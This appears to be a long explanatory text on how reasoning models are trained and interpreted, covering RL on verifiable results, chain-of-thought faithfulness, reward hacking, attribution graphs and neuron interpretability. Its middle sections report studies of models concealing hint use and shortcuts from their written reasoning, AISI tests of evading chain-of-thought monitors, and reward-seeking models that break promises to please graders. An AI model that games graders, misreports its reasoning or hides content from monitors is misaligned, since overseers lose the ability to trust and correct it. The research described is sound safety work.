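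The three-token vocabulary from the first section, with scores 2, 1 and 0, shows the size of the effect. The middle token had probability 0.245. Suppose the model picked that token and training can change the scores directly, with a step size of 0.1. The token's probability rises to 0.290 if the answer was right and falls to 0.231 if it was wrong.

All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so training on a right answer that contains a blunder and a later correction makes the blunder more likely too. Over many problems this mostly averages out, because blunders are more common in wrong answers. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has an 8% chance of a right answer among eight, so most of the learning comes from problems it can already solve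 some of the time.

### From a forecast to a rule for acting

The update is very similar to pretraining, except that the model writes the text it trains on, and each token's weight, called the advantage, depends on the result and can be negative. If the text came from the web and every token had an advantage of 1, the update would be pretraining.

Training on results changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose 60% of published solutions to some kind of problem begin with method A and 40% with method B, and the model succeeds half the time with A and 80% of the time with B. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4, and a model that chooses methods at those rates solves 62% of the problems. Training on results favors always choosing B, which solves 80%. If the model ends up giving B a probability of 0.99, that number describes how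 often the model will choose B and is a bad forecast of what people write. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule that sets the probability of each choice a policy.

InstructGPT's training had already moved toward training on results, but it included a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the starting model. A program that checks a sum is harder to exploit than a reward model, so some developers have weakened or dropped the penalty.

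The reward also doesn't depend on how the intermediate steps are worded, as long as the answer is right. Researchers have seen chains of thought fill up with odd and seemingly nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that training on results permits unlimited drift in wording, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In its experiments, drift appeared when the task required behavior that the researchers could not draw out of the base model by other means.

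The same paper proves that developers cannot limit the drift without also limiting the expected reward. Intuitively, a rule against certain texts can never raise the highest possible score, and may lower it by excluding the text that earns that score. DeepSeek found a mild form of this trade-off. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of thought, and adding a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance.

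### Why writing out the steps adds computation

Each run through a network uses the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers, so it can perform at most 36 rounds of computation in sequence before it scores the next token.

Suppose a model with 36 layers has to start with 7 and double it 100 times, keeping only the last digit each time. The results are 4, 8, 6, 2, then 4 again. If each doubling takes one layer, a single run has enough layers for only 36 doublings. The stored results from earlier positions don't remove this limit, because attention in any layer can read only what those positions computed before that layer. No layer at the next position can read a result that first appears in layer 36. But if the model writes the result down, the new token enters the next run at the first layer. With one result per token, 100 doublings take 100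 runs, or 3,600 layers in sequence.

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealized transformer allowed to write out a polynomial number of steps before answering can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Without those steps, the transformer can solve only a class of problems that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

The limit applies to a particular method of answering more than to the question itself. The digits repeat every four steps, so a network that has learned this pattern can answer "2" for the hundredth doubling without writing out any steps. A long chain of thought also lets a model try an approach, test the result and start over, and training rewards these habits whenever they lead to the right answer.

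### New abilities or existing ones

Reasoning models revived the question of whether post-training adds abilities or draws out existing ones, which the work on LIMA had left open. According to Marks and colleagues, AI developers commonly think it mainly draws out existing ones. For example, a base model can write excellent code but often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is the more probable continuation.

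Yue and colleagues (2025) provided the best-known evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained on results beat their base models when k was small, but the base models solved more problems when k was large.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

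| | Chance on problem X | Chance on problem Y | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it has also removed a rare approach that solved problem Y. Yue and colleagues concluded from further analysis that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could introduce new reasoning patterns.

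Results at high values of k need careful interpretation, though. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random has a 63% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. A model could also, in principle, produce any solution, because softmax gives every possible text some probability. Suppose a proof depends on 50 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It completes the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which in practice is never. If training on easier problems raises the accuracy of each decision to 98%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. One could describe this training as eliciting 50 existing skills or as creating the ability to prove the theorem.

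The replies to Yue and colleagues largely relied on longer or more gradual training. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported that after prolonged training, models solved some kinds of problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if the problems follow a curriculum.

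Studies of individual skills disagree as well. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues, who cite both studies, call the question "very poorly understood". In principle, reinforcement learning doesn't need human data. In 2017, networks that started from random parameters reached superhuman play in chess and Go without seeing any human games.

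*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the parameters of a pretrained model are densely surrounded by those of specialists in many different tasks. Its method changes the parameters at random, keeps the versions that score best and combines their predictions. Its success suggests that much of what further training finds is already near the pretrained model's parameters, so training has little need to build it.

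*CO-GRAFT* (2026) measures the sources of the gains from training agents that search for information before answering, which reached 32 percentage points. A trained model and its untrained predecessor wrote each answer together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing the search query and extracting the final answer. The paper tested all 16 ways of dividing the roles to measure how much each contributed. Better search queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formatted answers, less of the gain came from reasoning and more from extracting the answer. In smaller base models, the gain came from reasoning and search decisions improving together. At least for this task, then, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning is better use of information the search had already found.

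These results conflict less than is often claimed. Short training on problems the model can sometimes solve mostly makes it solve them more reliably, while long training that builds on its own successes can teach it to find solutions that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would produce.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test the claim that language models can only recombine their training text, because proofs can be checked and experts know what earlier work contains. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the result as innovative because it used ideas from a distant field, although a critic could still call that ambitious recombination.

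On October 6, OpenAI released more than 370 further results. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model wrote the papers. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for doing so almost certainly doesn't exist. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

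The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward this proof for many years. She writes in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this kind of proof, a code is a way of writing a solution with so much redundancy that a test can detect errors by reading only a few bits. Earlier attempts used standard constructions such as the long code and the short code, and Moshkovitz says the new code is neither. She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thinks that one may exist.

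Other experts found new ideas elsewhere in the release. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, saw novel ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but found it needlessly hard to read. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign. About 42% of the papers had a formal proof at that point.

Whether this refutes the claim about recombination depends on what counts as recombination. Every proof, including every human proof, combines known definitions and rules of inference, so in that sense the claim is true but rules out nothing. The more interesting version is that a model's output stays close to patterns in its training text. A computer-checked proof containing a construction that a specialist does not recognize is very strong evidence against that version. The check matters because a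 system that only mimicked proofs could also write something that looks strange to an expert, but not a valid proof.

Moshkovitz also complains that the paper mentions earlier works without explaining why they apply, and that its citations are often irrelevant. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to collect the main claims about one component from across the paper. Such writing is what one might expect if training had rewarded correct proofs much more than readable ones, and the model had learned the rest of its writing by imitation, but this is a guess. The proof alone does not settle the dispute about elicitation, because it does not show how many attempts came before it or what the base model could have done.

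### How far the written reasoning reflects the computation

Written steps that carry intermediate results may reveal something about how a model reached its answer, but they can also leave out the decisive factor. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

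Reasoning models did only somewhat better. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. They also trained a model in six settings that each had a shortcut to the reward. The model learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the shortcut in less than 2% of its chains of thought.

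Sometimes a model's answer contradicts its reasoning. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its chain of thought that this was correct, but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They attributed this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, which evidently affected the answer without going through the chain of thought.

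A chain of thought is probably more informative the more the model needs it. A model can use a hint without writing about it, as with the user identities that Zhong and colleagues tested. When a problem takes more steps than the model's layers can perform, at least some of the intermediate results must pass through the text, even if the wording is strange. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says written reasoning offers a unique opportunity to check AI systems for intent to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

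Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that models need the text less than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. (A later section covers what models represent without writing it down.)

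The AISI researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures whether models can leave content out when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that such omissions matter because developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning.

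### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Training on results makes a model better at whatever the scoring program measures, which may not be what the developer intended. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known failure, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without solving the task as intended. For example, a model might write the expected outputs into a program so that it passes its tests. Developers can use a monitor to detect and penalize such cheating, but the penalty may also teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confined what the model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect.

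Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because it concerns the reasons for a behavior. Meinke (2026) defines it in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a network that controlled a boat in a racing game circled to collect points, but it was not seeking reward because it had no concept of one. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking.

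Such a model behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They studied versions saved at different stages of training from OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, in a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The experiment had three steps:

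1. They wrote a large set of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. A second set reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model had made an explicit promise and could finish only by breaking it.

An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when its training documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues put these claims in training documents rather than in a prompt, where a model might not believe them or might recognize them as a test.

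The result was similar in a less dramatic setting, where the documents said that the grader and the users preferred different programming styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the models used the grader's preferred style more often as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two authorities that were not graders, the models' choices changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions of the models had just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

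The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents about honesty account for most of the gap. The early version broke it less often after reading either set, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. Both versions were unfinished models, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the situation rather than as a fixed trait of a model.

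The chains of thought revealed part of this behavior. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the models reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so reading the chains of thought would have missed some of these actions.

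Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. Changing a model's belief about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating copy's by 86.

### Why such traits spread

Training makes any habit more common if the attempts that show it score better, even a habit no developer means to reward, such as reasoning about the grader. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in 50% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Training the model to repeat its successful attempts multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 50/40, or 1.25, in each round. If nothing else changes, ten rounds raise its share from 10% to 51%. The reasoning doesn't have to cause the success directly, as long as the two are correlated.

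In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of argument into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

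The effect can be large even in a crude calculation. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, and each round of training there multiplies its odds by 1.5, while a round in any environment multiplies the odds of a general strategy by 1.25. If all 20 rounds of training take place in the trick's environment, its odds grow by a factor of about 3,300 and those of the general strategy by about 87. If training instead consists of one round in each of 20 environments, the trick's odds grow only by a factor of 1.5, while those of the general strategy still grow by about 87.

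An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, found in a toy model that the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before reward-seeking took over. The boundary was roughly a straight line when both quantities were plotted on logarithmic scales.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published in December 2026 by the pseudonymous writer vigji, repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on results. A shorter or less varied training run could explain the result under the framework of van der Weij and colleagues, but so could a difference between the models or in how they learned from the documents. A more direct test of the framework's prediction would train versions of one open model on the same number of problems, drawn from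 few environments for some versions and from many for others.

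## 2025 to 2026: following the computation inside one answer

A chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer, and many answers come without a chain of thought. In those cases researchers have to look for the intermediate steps in the model's internal activity. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for mapping the steps behind a single token in a diagram called an attribution graph, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

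### How an attribution graph is made

The natural units for such a map are neurons, the individual entries in the list that a feed-forward part computes between its two matrix multiplications. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In one image model, for example, the same neuron was active for pictures of cats' faces and for the front ends of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a more readable copy of the feed-forward parts and traced the steps in the copy:

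1. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every feed-forward part. Its units are called features, and the copy of Haiku has 30 million of them. Training also penalizes activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token position. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, for example as "Texas".
2. For the prompt under study, they add back whatever the copy gets wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also take the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
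3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one.
4. They remove the features and links that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which still account for about 80% of the behavior that the full graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.
5. They test the map by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

The third step is simple because fixing the attention weights turns every link into a multiplication. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, it contributes

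$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a "say Austin" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 4. "Texas" has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5, and "capital" has activity 3 and a connection of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so the total is 5 and the feature is active. Without "Texas" the total would be 3, and the feature would stay silent.

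The fifth step matters because the copy may compute the same output in a different way. The best copy of a small 18-layer model, run without the corrections, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy prompts beforehand. Some of an intervention's effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

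"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases are good evidence that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but we can infer little from them about how common it is.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

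Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first work out the state and then its capital. The graph contains the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

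Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The invented example in the first section, where replacing France with Japan changed "Paris" to "Tokyo", describes the same kind of test. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it continue with something other than a capital.

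A medical prompt gave a similar result. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the answer. When researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.

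A model can also use the same intermediate steps in different languages. Haiku used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, where a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

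The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of references, Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 plus 36, and the same feature helped produce the answer, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The two numbers never appear side by side in the text, so memorizing sums would not be enough to explain this. Haiku has memorized the one-digit addition table and can apply it wherever a sum is needed.

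When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for "95" in that conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums were correct, while its explanations imitate training text in which people describe the method taught in school. The explanation also came after the answer, so unlike a chain of thought, it could not have helped produce the answer.

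### Familiar names

Models learn to guess during training, and post-training teaches the Assistant to avoid guessing. Given plain text with no chat layout, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The graph for the chat reply contains a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default because features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate them. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". When the researchers activated those "known" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku output an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

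A familiar name can switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even when the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the question was about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, those features were inactive and the model answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

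This explains one way a model can end up stating an invented fact, but the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the best-known case, Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model represented possible rhymes before it wrote the first word of the second line, rather than only when it reached the end.

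Those features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The researchers also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had no effect at any token other than the line break.

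Haiku wrote one token at a time, but its choice of each token depended partly on a word it would write several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the others, or the copy may lack the features that would show the planning.

### Planning in other models

Haiku's parameters are not public, and training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, so outside researchers looked for simpler tests. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activity at the end of 85 lines that shared a rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token of a new poem. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing"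 without steering. When steered toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the upcoming rhyme affects the earlier words in a couplet's second line. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the ending. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. A test with questions gave similar results. Steering a model from an answer such as "eye" toward one such as "heart" also made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. They concluded that implicit planning is universal in these models, down to 1 billion parameters.

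That conclusion depends on what counts as planning. In most of the models, steering worked when applied to the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. Changing the representation of "wing" toward "light" may only change the model's record of how the first line ended. The model could use this record when producing the rhyme, without having chosen a word in advance. Steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan was found, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

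*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and the words that lead up to it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but there is no backward planning because it would write "is" next anyway.

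Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the later noun, "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The smaller models often had the information they needed. In a similar test with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

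Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" in the graphs, and these fed into features for the article. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activity by five corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the effect must have passed through intermediate steps, because it was much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed. A feature for "accountant" might also raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together.

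Couplets were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering gave it a new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any easier to reach. The graphs suggest this is because the model wrote most of the second line with little preparation, and only as the end approached did features for "near the end of a line" make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. A few graphs contained features for a specific word slightly ahead, such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

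Both groups tested Qwen-3 models but reached different conclusions, partly because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while they compared the two lead-ups, and this steering could hide a modest contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but a line could pass their test if only its last few words prepared for the rhyme. The results are compatible if many models prepare a few words ahead but few plan a whole line.

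### When a probe finds a plan that the model does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two kinds of evidence on the same task. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break. The probes worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, and the signal grew with model size in all three families. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models do not always carry this much information about later words.

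They then replaced the activity at one token with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. If the model used what was stored there, the second line should take on the new rhyme. This table gives the share of lines that did so when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in all layers at once:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
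| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly depended on the line break. In its early layers, replacing the last word changed the rhyme. Around layer 30 that effect dropped sharply, and replacing the line break changed the rhyme instead, with the effect peaking at 63% when only layer 33 was replaced. Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, and the margin of error around the 63% is wide (48% to 78%), but the gap between this model and the others is far larger than this uncertainty. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked in this model.

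The probes correctly detected the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3. Attention there had probably copied it from the word just before, along with much other information, but the later tokens depended on the word itself for the rhyme. So even a probe whose accuracy grows with model size, which looks like an emerging ability, can be detecting information that later tokens don't depend on.

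The near-zero results show only that a wrong rhyme at the line break does not override the right one at the last word. A model might still use the rhyme at the line break if the one at the last word were unavailable, just as the model in the first section could have used a second copy of the continent.

### Neurons or learned features

Attribution graphs depend on the learned copy, which researchers built because they considered neurons unreadable. The evidence for that view had seemed strong. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small one-layer model were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI researchers could explain about 1.7% of the neurons they studied.

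Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons with learned features had put neurons at a disadvantage, because researchers had usually measured the output of a feed-forward part, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with learned features.

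Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must be singular. They kept a chosen set of neurons, fixed all the others at their average activity, and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong verb. If the full model favors the right verb by 4 points, a model with every neuron fixed favors neither, and the kept neurons alone give 3.8 points, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons brought it close to 1. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in a chat version of the same model. They found small groups that represented steps such as the one from city to state, and could change the answer by steering those groups.

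Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the dispute to a wider audience in October 2026. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition in 2019, but now thinks that circuit was misread. The essay argues that neurons group related things much more often than arbitrary ones. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron's behavior incoherent.

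Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and says the exact share depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which splits its feed-forward parts into experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activity on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages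 were random text. A neuron described as responding to Colorado is simple to rule out in a recipe, but much harder to rule out in an article about Utah. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest why neurons had seemed harder to interpret than they are. Earlier work described a neuron by what activates it. They also looked at what it adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens (covered in a later section). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they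 sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that changing a single fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those represent something related to the fact.

The main challenge so far concerns how many neurons a full explanation would need. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. Including it raises the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to 18%.

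These numbers do not contradict the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues reported, because those neurons explained only one choice between two verbs. inneratom-ai asked what a model needs to predict general text almost as well as before. Even if most neurons have a clear job, a full account of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them. The challenge counts neurons without checking what they do, so it does not test Cammarata's 90% claim, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

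Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models use superposition to compress information in the residual stream, where the need for space is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need learned tools for the residual stream.

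Trained tools are still useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons selected for the task steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Building attribution graphs from neurons would remove the need to train a copy, along with the error nodes that the copy introduces. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that their procedure can run on neurons, but it would still take the attention weights as given. In the example of opposites, the features for "opposite" help produce "large" partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. A graph that holds attention fixed cannot show that step, whether it uses features or neurons.

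## February 2026: the assistant as a character selected by training

Attribution graphs explain single tokens, but regular users of a chat model also notice a character whose tone, habits and apparent values persist from one answer to the next. In February 2026 Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, a theory of where that character comes from and how training changes it. The idea goes back to "Simulators" and the work on role play, and they don't claim it is new. They aimed to name it, state it and collect the evidence.

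### Training as evidence about a character

The theory makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a network to write as many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. For a speaker labeled "Assistant", the network has a probability distribution over what sort of character this might be.
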